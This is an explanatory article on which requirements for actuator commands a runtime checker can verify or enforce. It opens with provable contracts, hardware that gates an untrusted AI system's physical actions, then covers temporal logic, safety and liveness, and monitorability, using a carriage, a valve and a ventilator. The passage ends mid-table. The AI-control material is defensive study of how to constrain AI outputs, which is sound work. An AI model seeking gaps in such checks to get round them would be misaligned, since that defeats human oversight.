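# Which properties of actuator commands can be checked and enforced at runtime

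## Commands, traces and the checker at the actuator

An actuator turns a command into a physical effect. For example, a motor receives a target speed and turns a wheel, and a valve receives "open" and lets water through. Engineers who do not fully trust the source of the commands can put a checker in front of the actuator to check each command before it takes effect. Computer scientists study such devices in two related fields, runtime verification and runtime enforcement. In runtime verification, the device monitors a running system and reports whether it meets a stated requirement. In runtime enforcement, it also intervenes to make the system meet the requirement.

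The practical question behind both fields is what a check can establish if a machine acts only on commands that pass it. The answer depends mostly on the requirement. Some requirements concern only the commands themselves, and a very simple device can enforce them. Others concern where the machine ends up, or what the people and objects around it do, and the commands alone do not contain enough information to determine whether those requirements are met.

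### Provable contracts

In AI safety, the question arises wherever someone proposes to control an AI system at the point where its output reaches the physical world. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is an ambitious proposal of this kind. They argue that fine-tuning a neural network towards human preferences is inadequate, not least because people can put openly available AI to malicious use, and that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. They therefore propose provable contracts, which are secure hardware that controls an action by first checking that it complies with a formal specification. The idea extends the smart contract, a program that a blockchain is sure to execute as written, to drones, robots, factories and the chips that run AI models.

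The hardware could run a simple check, such as verifying a cryptographic signature or a mathematical proof that the AI system supplies with its request. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick, and the checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python proof checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics. A small device that people understand could therefore check requests from an AI system that nobody understands. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same split between finding and checking proofs to the tool calls of AI agents.

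Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate what such hardware could prevent with a scenario in which terrorists have an AI design a virus, hire a chemistry laboratory to synthesise its DNA, and release it from drones. They propose a check at every stage. The synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drone's control system would not let it fly without one.

The word "proof" rather obscures how much their examples differ in what a check would need. A lock that opens only for the right key needs just the key. An AI system with an expiry date also needs a clock, and one that may run only inside a given territory needs a position sensor. An aircraft that refuses to fly into buildings needs its position and speed, some account of how quickly it can turn, and an up-to-date map of the buildings. In the DNA example, the harm would occur in human bodies, later and far from the machine.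 A check cannot identify that harm from an order for a DNA sequence unless someone has already supplied a theory of which sequences are dangerous.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "provably physically impossible" for a system to violate such a contract. This is true only to the extent that the mathematical description behind the proof matches the hardware, the sensors and the world. Their list of open problems includes these possible mismatches. They ask for a rigorous treatment of physical devices, from locks and motors to DNA synthesisers, with bounds on the error from describing a physical system as a computation. They also ask for trustworthy sensors, since an attacker might hack a single video camera.

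### A carriage and a valve

Two toy machines are enough to bring out most of these differences.

A carriage runs on a straight rail towards a wall 10 m from its starting point. Every 0.1 s its motor receives a command, an acceleration *a*, which the maker permits to lie between −2 and +2 m/s². The motor holds that acceleration until the next command arrives. A negative value slows the carriage on its way to the wall, or drives it backwards from a standstill. The motor cannot take it past 3 m/s in either direction. Write *x* for the distance from the start and *v* for the speed. As long as the speed stays short of the cap, one command changes them to

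*v*′ = *v* + 0.1*a*  and  *x*′ = *x* + 0.1*v* + 0.005*a*.

A valve that feeds a tank responds to two commands, "open" and "close", and stays as it is when no command arrives. While the valve is open, water flows into the tank if there is water in the supply pipe. A sensor in the tank may report the level as low, middle or high. Real plants contain many such arrangements. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) models a water-treatment system with three tanks, each controlled by its own small industrial computer. One of these computers opens and closes a valve between two tanks in response to signals like these.

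### Events, traces and properties

A checker can receive commands, sensor readings and clock ticks. Commands come from the controller, the computer that runs the machine. Sensor readings come from the machine or its surroundings, and clock ticks arrive at regular intervals to mark the passage of time. Lanotte and colleagues use the same three kinds of event, and add a signal that ends each cycle of the controller's program and messages between controllers. Commands are controllable events because a checker can stop them, whereas readings and ticks are observable-only.

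Without ticks, a record that ends in "open" is the same one second after the valve opened as an hour later, so no device could tell from it how long the tank has been filling. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, deal with time differently. They stamp every command with its time, and where a tick brings no new command, they add a "stutter" event that leaves the previous command in force.

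A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run of the machine. A run of the valve might begin with open, tick, tick, close, tick. A *prefix* is a finite beginning of a trace, such as open, tick, tick. Formally, *u* is a prefix of the trace *t* when *t* = *uv* for some continuation *v*. At any moment a checker has only a prefix, which may have many possible continuations.

The theory usually treats complete traces as infinite, although real machines eventually stop running. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend this convention for checkers in particular. A checker has observed only part of a run that is still going on, and a logic made for finished runs would treat the latest event as the last one. For example, if a valve is open now, such a logic would wrongly conclude that it stays open for good.

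A *property* is the set of traces that meet some requirement. "The valve never receives two 'open' commands without a 'close' between them" is the set of all traces that contain no such pair. Two wordings that allow the same traces therefore describe the same property. A requirement that can't be judged one trace at a time, such as "fewer than one run in a thousand ends in an overflow", is not a property, because it doesn't determine whether any single trace is good or bad.

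### What a requirement is about

A trace consists of events, but people who write requirements mostly care about other things, such as how full the tank is. It therefore helps to identify what each requirement concerns. A permitted range of accelerations concerns only the command. A requirement that the carriage stay short of the wall, or that the tank not overflow, concerns the machine's physical state. A requirement that the carriage stand still while a person is on the rail concerns the surroundings.

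Whether a requirement concerns the physical state or the surroundings depends on what is assumed. "*x* stays below 10" keeps the carriage from a collision only while the wall is the nearest obstacle. If someone leaves a crate on the rail at 7 m, the carriage can hit it while still meeting that requirement. The underlying requirement was to avoid obstacles, which concerns the surroundings, and the limit of 10 assumed where the nearest one would be.

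Sarwar and colleagues test their method on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front. The acceleration command must lie between −3 and +3 m/s². The car's speed is part of its physical state. The car must stay more than 10 m behind the car ahead, but this distance also depends on the other driver. Sarwar and colleagues therefore assume that the car ahead keeps to a constant 50 km/h. This assumption is convenient for an example, but the following car cannot enforce it.

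### Monitors, gates and enforcers

Checkers also differ in what they may do about a bad command. A *monitor* only gives verdicts. It can raise an alarm when the carriage receives an acceleration of 5 m/s², but the command still goes through. A *gate* lets each command through or refuses it, so a provable contract in Tegmark and Omohundro's sense is a gate. An *enforcer* may also replace a command, delay it, or insert one that the controller never issued. In the cruise-control example, a faulty controller would bring the car too close, so Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer delays one acceleration command by 0.29 s, drops another, and later inserts a deceleration.

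Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Lanotte and colleagues use "monitor" for a device that suppresses commands and emits others in their place, which is an enforcer under the definitions above.

A checker should run on separate hardware, because malware that takes over an industrial controller may also compromise a check running on the same computer. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reprogrammed the centrifuge controllers at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Lanotte and colleagues therefore put their checker in a physically independent device between the controller and the plant, with no internet or USB access. This device must also be secured, but they argue that it has much less to do than the controller. The controller runs the whole process, communicates with the outside and receives all the upgrades, while the device enforces one stated property and nobody may reconfigure it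 during operation.

A *local checker* is the simplest kind of checker and may be the easiest to trust. It uses only the events at its own interface and a fixed amount of memory, with no model of the machine or its surroundings. It can store the last command or run a timer up to a fixed limit, but it cannot keep a tally that grows for as long as the machine runs. It also cannot calculate the carriage's position from a list of accelerations, because the two equations for *x* and *v* are already a model of the machine.

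The device can, however, use a number that an engineer has worked out beforehand. One requirement that Lanotte and colleagues discuss contains the number of control cycles in which an open valve would make a tank overflow. That number already accounts for the physics of the tank, which was worked out at the design stage, so the device only has to count cycles.

### The temporal operators

Requirements that span time are easy to state ambiguously in English. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for proofs about computer programs, extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators that refer to later moments. It treats a trace as a sequence of steps. For the carriage and the valve, one step can be the interval between two ticks, together with the commands and readings that fall within it.

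| Operator | Symbol | What it requires at a given step | Actuator example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | □φ | φ holds at this step and every later one | □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2): every acceleration command stays within the permitted range |
| eventually | ◇φ | φ holds at this step or some later one | ◇close: the valve receives "close" sooner or later |
| next | ◯φ | φ holds at the following step | ◯close: the valve receives "close" in the next step |
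| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at this step or some later one, and φ holds at every step before that | (*a* = 0) U clear: every command to the carriage is zero until a sensor reports the rail clear |

Many authors write G, F and X for always, eventually and next.

Amjad and colleagues define two of the four operators, next and until, directly and derive the other two from them. Let *t*|*i* stand for the trace *t* without its first *i* steps. Then *t* satisfies ◯φ when *t*|1 satisfies φ. It satisfies φ U ψ when there is some *i* such that *t*|*i* satisfies ψ, and *t*|*j* satisfies φ for every *j* smaller than *i*. "Eventually φ" is short for "true U φ", where "true" holds at every step, and "always φ" is short for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ doesn't fail at any step.

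The "next" operator gives another reason to prefer infinite traces, in which every step has a successor. The last step of a finite trace has none, so a logic for finite traces has to define what "next" means there. *LeanLTL* (2025), which formalises such logics in the proof assistant Lean, describes the usual solution of using two operators, a strong next that is false at the last step and a weak next that is true there.

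"Until" is stricter here than in ordinary English because it requires the second condition to hold at some point. Suppose that a carriage stands at the start of its rail, every command it receives is zero, and the sensor never reports the rail clear. This run violates (*a* = 0) U clear because the signal never comes, even though most people would say that the carriage did as it was told. Satisfying the rule therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the commands. A rule meant to restrict only the commands needs the weak until, φ W ψ, which is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ and allows for a signal that never comes.

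Useful requirements mostly combine several operators. □(open → ◇close) requires that a "close" follow every "open". It sets no deadline, and a run in which the valve closes after a month satisfies it as well as one in which it closes after a second. To set a deadline one can string together several uses of "next":

□(high → (◯close ∨ ◯◯close ∨ ◯◯◯close))

Under this formula, whenever the sensor reports a high level, the valve receives "close" within the next three steps. Lanotte and colleagues include a pattern of this kind, which they call "bounded eventually", among their requirements for industrial controllers. With steps of 0.1 s, a one-minute deadline would need a formula with 600 alternatives, so it is easier to write ◇≤*n* φ for "φ holds within the next *n* steps". The requirement for the valve then becomes □(high → ◇≤3 close).

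## Safety and liveness properties of commands

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport distinguished the two in a 1977 paper on proving that concurrent processes work correctly together. For a program that computes an answer, never stopping with a wrong answer is a safety property, and eventually stopping is a liveness property. The rule □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2) for the carriage's motor is a safety property. A command to accelerate at 5 m/s² breaks it, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The requirement that a valve eventually close is a liveness property, and a valve that has stood open for a year may still meet it by closing tomorrow.

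### The definitions

Lamport's phrases don't define what counts as bad or good. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) replaced them with definitions that use only traces and prefixes. A finite prefix *u* is a *bad prefix* for a property *P* if *uv* ∉ *P* for every infinite continuation *v*, so nothing that happens after *u* can undo the violation.

*P* is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix:

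for every *t* ∉ *P* there is a finite prefix *u* of *t* such that *uv* ∉ *P* for every *v*.

*P* is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes at all:

for every finite *u* there is some *v* such that *uv* ∈ *P*.

Most of the rules for the carriage and the valve are easy to place.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2) | safety | The first command outside the range completes a bad prefix |
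| No two "open" commands without a "close" between them | safety | The second "open" completes a bad prefix |
| □(high → ◇≤3 close) | safety | A high reading and then three steps without "close" form a bad prefix |
| ◇close | liveness | "Close" can follow any prefix |
| □(open → ◇close) | liveness | One more "close" answers every earlier "open" |

Whether a property is a safety or a liveness property has little to do with whether a machine is safe in the engineer's sense. The rule □(*a* = 2) is a safety property because the first command with any other value violates it permanently. But a carriage that follows this rule from rest reaches its top speed of 3 m/s after 1.5 s, when it is 7.75 m from the wall, and hits the wall about 2.6 s later.

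The bad thing in a safety property must happen at an identifiable point in the trace, but the good thing in a liveness property can be spread over the whole trace. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a process that must make progress infinitely often, a requirement that no single event can satisfy.

Alpern and Schneider also considered whether "liveness" should cover more or less than this. They argue that it can't cover more, because a property with even one bad prefix prohibits something and is to that extent a safety property. Narrower definitions leave out requirements that plainly belong. One candidate required that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite prefix is put in front. The rule □(open → ◇close) fails this test, because a trace with no "open" and no "close" satisfies it, but putting a single "open" in front of that trace violates it. Alpern and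 Schneider admit that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" were never exact notions.

Any number of safety properties combined form another safety property, but a combination of liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the valve receives only 'open'" and "from some point on, the valve receives only 'close'" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, whose topological ideas Alpern and Schneider used, was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason. The only property in both classes is the set of all traces, which requires nothing.

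### A guard and a spindle

Many practical requirements belong to neither class. A milling machine has a spindle, the shaft that turns the cutting tool, and a guard that keeps hands away from it. The guard must stay closed until the spindle stops:

closed U stopped

The requirement that the guard stay closed until the spindle stops is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. If the guard opens while the spindle is turning, the trace up to that moment is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation can satisfy the requirement. This rules out liveness. A trace in which the guard stays closed and the spindle turns forever also violates the requirement, because "until" requires the spindle to stop eventually. That trace has no bad prefix, since the spindle might still stop at any moment, so the requirement is not a safety property.

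A trace satisfies the requirement closed U stopped exactly when it satisfies both a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is closed W stopped, where W is the weak until. It requires the guard to stay closed until the spindle has stopped, or forever if the spindle never stops. The liveness property is ◇stopped, which requires the spindle to stop eventually. A checker on the guard's lock can enforce the safety property by refusing to unlock, provided that it receives the spindle's speed. Stopping the spindle depends on the motor, the brake and whoever controls them.

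### The decomposition theorem

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property *P*, the safety property is the *safety closure* cl(*P*), the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for *P*.

1. cl(*P*) contains *P*. A trace in *P* has no bad prefix, because the trace itself continues each of its prefixes in a way that satisfies *P*.
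2. cl(*P*) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(*P*) has a prefix *u* that is bad for *P*. Every trace that begins with *u* shares that bad prefix, so it lies outside cl(*P*) too.
3. Let *L* consist of all traces in *P* together with all traces outside cl(*P*). Then *L* is a liveness property. Take any finite prefix *u*. If *u* is not bad for *P*, some continuation of it lies in *P*, and so in *L*. If *u* is bad for *P*, every continuation lies outside cl(*P*), and so in *L*.
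4. The intersection of cl(*P*) and *L* is *P*, because every member of *L* that is not in *P* lies outside cl(*P*).

The closure is also the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Any larger safety property prohibits less, so each of its bad prefixes is also bad for *P*. Thus cl(*P*) excludes everything that a finite observation could show to violate *P*.

For the guard, the closure is closed W stopped, as before. The liveness half from step 3 is slightly weaker than ◇stopped because it also admits every trace in which the guard opens too early. The safety half excludes those traces, so the decomposition still holds. The liveness half is therefore not unique, and the proof constructs the most permissive one.

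A second theorem in the same paper is a reason not to read too much into the first. If there are at least two different events, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For example, one weakened version of the carriage's range rule also admits every trace that ends in an endless run of zeros, and another also admits every trace that ends in an endless run of ones. Both versions are liveness properties, because any prefix can be continued in either way. No trace ends in both, so the only traces that satisfy both versions are those that satisfy the original range rule. Writing a requirement as a list of liveness properties therefore doesn't show that it is harmless to ignore at runtime. That depends on the closure of their intersection.

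Alpern and Schneider's own proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits. Two traces count as close if they agree for a long time before they differ. Safety properties are the closed sets, which contain all their limits, and liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every trace. For example, suppose a valve receives "close" after one step in the first trace, after two steps in the second, and so on. All these traces satisfy ◇close, but they approach the trace in which "close" never arrives, which violates ◇close. The property lacks one of its limits, so it is not a safety property.

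Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem again in 2026, checking every step with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They start from the complement of a safety property, which is a *guarantee property*, and the complement of a liveness property, which they call a *morbidity property*. Every trace in a guarantee property has a finite prefix that ensures its membership. For any property *P*, the traces whose membership in *P* is settled by a finite prefix form a guarantee property, and the remaining traces of *P* form a morbidity property. Every property is therefore a union of the two kinds, and taking complements gives the 1985 theorem.

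### Computing the split from an automaton

The proof shows that the safety and liveness parts exist but gives no procedure for finding them. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives one for requirements expressed as Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and moves between them as it reads a trace one step at a time. It accepts an infinite trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often, and rejects the trace if it meets a step for which its current state has no transition. Algorithms can translate temporal formulas into such automata.

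An automaton with two states is enough for the guard. It starts in "waiting", a non-accepting state, and stays there while the guard is closed and the spindle is turning. When the spindle stops, the automaton moves to "finished", an accepting state that it never leaves. If the guard opens while the spindle is turning, the automaton has no transition to take from "waiting", so it rejects.

The safety half comes from deleting every state that cannot reach an accepting state and marking the rest as accepting. The guard's automaton has no such states to delete. Once "waiting" is accepting, the automaton can stay there forever, so it accepts exactly the traces of closed W stopped. The liveness half comes from making the same deletions but keeping the original marking, then adding an accepting state that the automaton never leaves and directing every missing transition to it. The resulting automaton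 accepts the set *L* of the proof, which contains the traces in which the spindle stops at some point or the guard opens too early.

The deletions matter when two requirements interfere. Suppose that a valve also accepts a command "lock". An engineer requires that the valve never receive "open" after "lock", and that it receive "open" at least once. The first rule is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A checker that enforces only the first rule allows "lock" as the first command, after which no continuation can satisfy both rules. In the automaton for both rules, this "lock" leads to a state from which no accepting state can be reached. The procedure deletes that state, so the safety half also forbids "lock" before the first "open", which neither rule forbids on its own.

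Martín Abadi and Lamport call a pair of safety and liveness requirements *machine closed* if every prefix that the safety part permits can be continued so as to satisfy both parts. The theorem's own pair is always machine closed, because a prefix of a trace in cl(*P*) is by definition not bad for *P*, but pairs that people write by hand may not be. Dederichs and Weber called arbitrary liveness properties "problematic". *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* replied that the observation was correct but attributed the problem to the nature of liveness, not to its definition. The "lock" example supports the reply, since no rewording of the definition would make its two rules easier to satisfy together.

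The construction works only for deterministic automata, in which each step leads to at most one next state. Some requirements, such as "from some point on, the valve stays closed", have no deterministic Büchi automaton. When the construction applies, its safety part can serve almost directly as the design for a local checker. The device stores the current state, moves to the next one at every step, and reports a violation when there is no transition. The number of states determines how much memory the device needs, however long the machine runs.

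### A ventilator and its deadline

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. The most important requirement on it is that it keeps delivering breaths:

□◇breath

The requirement that a ventilator always eventually deliver another breath is a liveness property. An hour without a breath does not violate it, because a breath every four seconds from then on would still satisfy it, even though the patient would have died in the first few minutes. A rule that the status lamp never turns blue is a safety property, so a requirement's class evidently does not depend on its importance.

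Adding a time limit to the formula makes the requirement a safety property. Suppose that each breath must follow the last within 10 s, and that the clock ticks every 0.1 s. Any prefix that ends in 101 ticks without a breath is then bad. Someone who knows how long the patient can wait has to set the limit, because it cannot be derived from the logic.

A deadline also has to be a definite number to be a safety property. "There is some limit that the gaps between breaths never exceed" is a liveness property, because whatever gaps have occurred so far, regular breaths from now on would keep all the gaps below some limit. If a manufacturer promises a bounded response time without naming the bound, no finite test can show that the promise was broken.

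In the ventilator's case, a tick of the clock completes the bad prefix. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) compares two policies that differ in this respect. The first forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failure, and the second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. Both are safety properties, even though a login violates the first and the passage of time violates the second. The difference strongly affects whether a checker can prevent the violation.

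In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study a logic that can express prohibitions and time-bounded responses. They prove that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula in this logic is satisfiable. In principle, an engineer can therefore check whether a set of deadlines contradicts itself before building anything.

Checking a deadline shows only whether it was met. Gaps of 4 s and 9.9 s both satisfy the ventilator's rule, though a nurse would want to know about the 9.9 s gap. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the safety and liveness classification to properties that assign each trace a value instead of only true or false.

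### Runs in which time stops

The argument that a deadline is a safety property relies on the unstated assumption that the clock keeps going. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) made this assumption explicit by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. Henzinger had worked out the details in his doctoral thesis, *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991).

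Suppose that the trace has no ticks and each event carries a timestamp instead. The ventilator delivers a breath at 0 s. Pressure readings follow at 5 s, 7.5 s, 8.75 s and so on, each halving the time left until 10 s. A second breath never comes, so the trace violates the deadline. But it has no bad prefix, because after each reading a breath could still arrive in time. Computer scientists call runs with infinitely many events in a finite time Zeno runs. In Henzinger's own example, infinitely many events all occur at time 0.

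Whether a deadline is a safety property therefore depends on which sequences of timestamps count as possible. Henzinger classified the general requirement that one event follow another within a fixed time. His analysis gives three different answers for the ventilator.

| Assumption about the timestamps | Class of the 10 s deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | liveness | After a reading stamped 11 s, a breath stamped 9 s could still follow |
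| They never decrease | neither | A reading stamped 11 s with no breath since 0 s completes a bad prefix, but the Zeno run violates the deadline without one |
| They never decrease, and they eventually pass every limit | safety | The clock must pass 10 s, and by then the prefix is bad |

Timestamps *diverge* if they eventually pass every limit. Let Φ be the set of traces that the assumptions allow. *P* is a safety property relative to Φ if every trace in Φ that violates *P* has a finite prefix with no continuation that lies in both Φ and *P*. It is a liveness property relative to Φ if every finite prefix of a trace in Φ has a continuation that lies in both Φ and *P*. The 1985 definitions are the special case in which Φ contains all traces.

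Divergence is a liveness property when nothing else is assumed, because any finite list of timestamps can be extended past any limit. A deadline requires something to happen eventually, and the clock's divergence supplies that liveness part. Henzinger also proved that a safety property remains one under every stronger assumption, so adding assumptions can turn other properties into safety properties but never the reverse. He concluded that people who verify programs can write a deadline in the natural way, as something that must happen, and then prove it with the simpler methods for safety properties.

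Divergence is a safe assumption for real equipment, because a communications link carries only so many messages per second, so infinitely many events need infinite time. The temporal formulas for the valve already include this assumption, because each step is the interval between two ticks, so a trace with infinitely many steps has infinitely many ticks. □(high → ◇≤3 close) could therefore be listed among the safety properties without stating an assumption about time.

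Φ may also express assumptions unrelated to clocks. Suppose the carriage's position *x* must stay below 10 m, and the trace contains readings of position and speed. If any sequence of readings is possible, a prefix that ends at 9 m and 3 m/s is not bad, since the next reading might be 9 m and 0 m/s. Now suppose Φ contains only the traces that obey the carriage's equations of motion and its permitted accelerations. At full braking, the carriage needs 1.5 s and 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s, so every prefix that ends at that speed and at 7.75 m or beyond is bad relative to Φ. The property has not changed, but a prefix can now be bad when the carriage is still 2.25 m short of the limit.

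### What the trace records

The choice of which events a trace records can determine whether a requirement is a safety property, a liveness property, or not a property of traces at all. For example, "the valve closes within 3 s of opening" is a safety property if the trace includes clock ticks, because a finite trace can then show a violation. A trace of commands alone doesn't record how long the valve stayed open, so the requirement no longer corresponds to any set of traces. The nearest one that does is □(open → ◇close), meaning that a close command eventually follows every open command. This is a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute.

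Whether a requirement counts as a safety property can depend on how the definition treats repeated states. Lamport's 1984 formal definition of safety assumed that repeating a state finitely often does not affect whether a property holds. Alpern and Schneider dropped this assumption because it excluded requirements such as "the value of *x* differs in any two successive states", which they thought should count as safety properties. For actuator commands, repetition also depends on how the log is recorded. Some recorders log each command once, when it arrives, while others log the command in force at every tick. If a valve opens once and stays open for three ticks, the first kind of log contains "open" and the second contains "open, open, open". A rule against two "open" commands in a row makes sense for the first kind of log, but on the second it reports a violation whenever the valve stays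 open for more than one tick.

Whether a rule is a safety property also depends on whether finite traces count as complete runs. An example is the rule that the first event must be "close". If all complete traces are infinite, this is a safety property, because any other first event completes a bad prefix. If finite traces count too, the empty trace violates the rule because it has no first event. But it is not a bad prefix, since it can still be extended with "close" to satisfy the rule, so the rule is not a safety property. Basin and colleagues use this example to show that the two conventions can give different classifications even for sets that contain only infinite traces.

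They make the same point with "always eventually a tick". This is a liveness property among all infinite traces. Among infinite traces in which time goes on forever, every trace satisfies it, so it is trivially a safety property. If the finite beginnings of those traces are also included, it is no longer a safety property, because a finite trace that ends in some other event violates the requirement, but adding one more tick makes the trace satisfy it.

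### Switching the device off

Every ventilator is eventually scrapped, so any trace we observe is finite. One may therefore object that liveness requirements serve no purpose, because no actual run can refute them and the infinite continuation that would satisfy them exists only in mathematics.

Because equipment has a limited lifetime, liveness requirements can be refuted in theory. If a valve lasts at most 20 years, "it eventually closes" amounts to "it closes within 20 years", which is a safety property. But a 20-year deadline is far too long to protect a tank from overflowing.

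The theory also covers devices that are switched off. Alpern and Schneider represent a terminated program by repeating its final state forever. If someone switches off the valve's controller while the valve is open, the trace continues with an open valve and no further commands, so it violates □(open → ◇close). If the controller closes the valve before it shuts down, the trace satisfies the formula. The requirement thus distinguishes a good shutdown procedure from a bad one, but only assuming that nobody will switch the controller back on, which the trace up to the shutdown cannot establish.

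The same convention exposes a careless formula for the ventilator. Any run that ends with the ventilator off for good violates □◇breath, even if the patient has recovered and gone home. The intended requirement is closer to

□(on → ◇(breath ∨ off))

so that whenever the ventilator is on, either another breath or a deliberate switch-off follows. This is still a liveness property, and it still needs a number before it can protect a patient.

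Liveness requirements can also rule out a bad design without anyone observing a run. A device that blocks every command satisfies every prohibition on commands, so adding more prohibitions cannot exclude it. For example, the valve never receives two "open" commands in a row, and the carriage never exceeds its permitted acceleration because it never moves. A requirement that the tank eventually fills does exclude this device, even before anyone has worked out how long filling should take.

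Engineers can prove that a program satisfies a safety or liveness property before the machine runs. Alpern and Schneider relate each class to a method of proof. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of control cycles left before the program sends "close". If that number starts at 50 and drops by one each cycle, the program must eventually send the command. The proof also gives a deadline of 50 cycles, which a checker at the valve can monitor by counting cycles.

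## Which properties a monitor can decide

A monitor gives verdicts on a whole trace after seeing only its beginning. For the carriage's range rule this is no great handicap, because a single command outside the range settles the matter. For other properties a monitor can wait forever. Researchers call a property *monitorable* if a monitor can still reach a definite verdict on it, but they have several definitions of "can still reach", and a property may pass one and fail another. ("Chain-of-thought monitorability" in AI safety is a different notion. It concerns how well an overseer can detect a language model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning.)

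### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, interpret temporal formulas on unfinished traces with three values, a scheme now usually called LTL3. For a formula φ and a finite prefix *u*, the verdict is

- *satisfied* if *uv* satisfies φ for every infinite continuation *v*,
- *violated* if *uv* violates φ for every infinite continuation *v*,
- *not yet known* in all other cases.

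A prefix with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix, and one with the verdict "satisfied" is a *good prefix*. For ◇close, the prefix "open, tick, close" is good because the valve has already received a "close", whatever happens next. Amjad and colleagues point out that "not yet known" is not really a third truth value. The complete trace will either satisfy or violate the formula, and the prefix does not yet determine which.

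Definite verdicts are permanent. If every continuation of *u* satisfies φ, so does every continuation of a longer prefix that begins with *u*. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that definite verdicts are also permanent for a monitor that sees only part of each event.

A monitor for a combination of rules can report a violation while separate monitors for the same rules are still undecided. The valve discussed earlier must never receive "open" after "lock" and must receive "open" at least once. If "lock" comes first, each rule could still be satisfied or violated, depending on whether "open" follows, so the separate monitors both report "not yet known". But no continuation satisfies both rules, so a monitor for the combination reports "violated" immediately.

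### Two rules for a valve

The rule □(open → ◇close) requires a "close" after every "open". A monitor's verdict on this rule does not depend on the prefix *u* it has seen.

1. Continue *u* with one "close" and then nothing but clock ticks. Every "open" in the trace now has a later "close", so the trace satisfies the rule, and *u* is not a bad prefix.
2. Continue *u* instead with one "open" and then nothing but clock ticks. That "open" never gets its "close", so the trace violates the rule, and *u* is not a good prefix.
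3. Since *u* could be any prefix, the rule has no good prefixes and no bad ones. The verdict is always "not yet known".

The monitor's verdict stays the same after a thousand correct openings and closings, or after a month with the valve open. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about requests and acknowledgements in a computer system, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a property.

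The rule ◇close requires only that the valve eventually close. Until the first "close" arrives, the trace could still satisfy or violate the rule. When that command arrives, the prefix becomes good and the monitor reports "satisfied". The monitor can never report "violated", because a "close" can follow any prefix. For the carriage's range rule, by contrast, the monitor can report "violated" after one bad command but can never report "satisfied", however many good commands arrive.

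Both valve rules are liveness properties, but a monitor can reach a verdict only on ◇close, so the distinction between safety and liveness does not determine which properties are monitorable. A monitor can reach a verdict on ◇close because it is a guarantee property, which means that every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. The milling machine's rule, closed U stopped, is also a guarantee property, although it is neither a safety nor a liveness property. A monitor can confirm it as soon as the spindle stops with the guard still closed.

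### Weak, ordinary and strong monitorability

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix the verdict stays "not yet known" whatever commands follow, so the operator may as well switch the monitor off. A prefix can be undecided without being ugly. Under ◇close, for example, every prefix without a "close" is undecided, but a "close" as the next command would satisfy the property.

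Amjad and colleagues compare three definitions of monitorability:

- A property is *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix is good or bad.
- It is *BLS monitorable*, after the initials of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, if no prefix is ugly. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to a definite verdict.
- It is *strongly monitorable* if every trace has a good or a bad prefix, so that a definite verdict always comes.

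The definitions differ in how they treat traces that never get a verdict. A strongly monitorable property has no such traces. A BLS monitorable property may have some, but every prefix can still be extended to a trace that gets a verdict. A weakly monitorable property needs only at least one trace that gets a verdict. Researchers disagree about which version Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined in 2006. Some read their early definition as the weak version and others as the BLS version.

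Every safety property is BLS monitorable, and Bollig gives a short argument for this. If no continuation of a prefix *u* violates the property, *u* is good. If some continuation violates it, that trace has a bad prefix, which either extends *u* or is no longer than *u*, in which case *u* is also bad. So *u* is never ugly. The same argument with "good" and "bad" exchanged covers guarantee properties.

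An *obligation property* combines finitely many safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or". Amjad and colleagues order all these classes and prove that each is strictly larger than the one before. Requirements on actuators can also show that the classes differ.

| Smaller class | Larger class | A requirement that is only in the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| strongly monitorable | safety | □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2) |
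| strongly monitorable | guarantee | ◇close |
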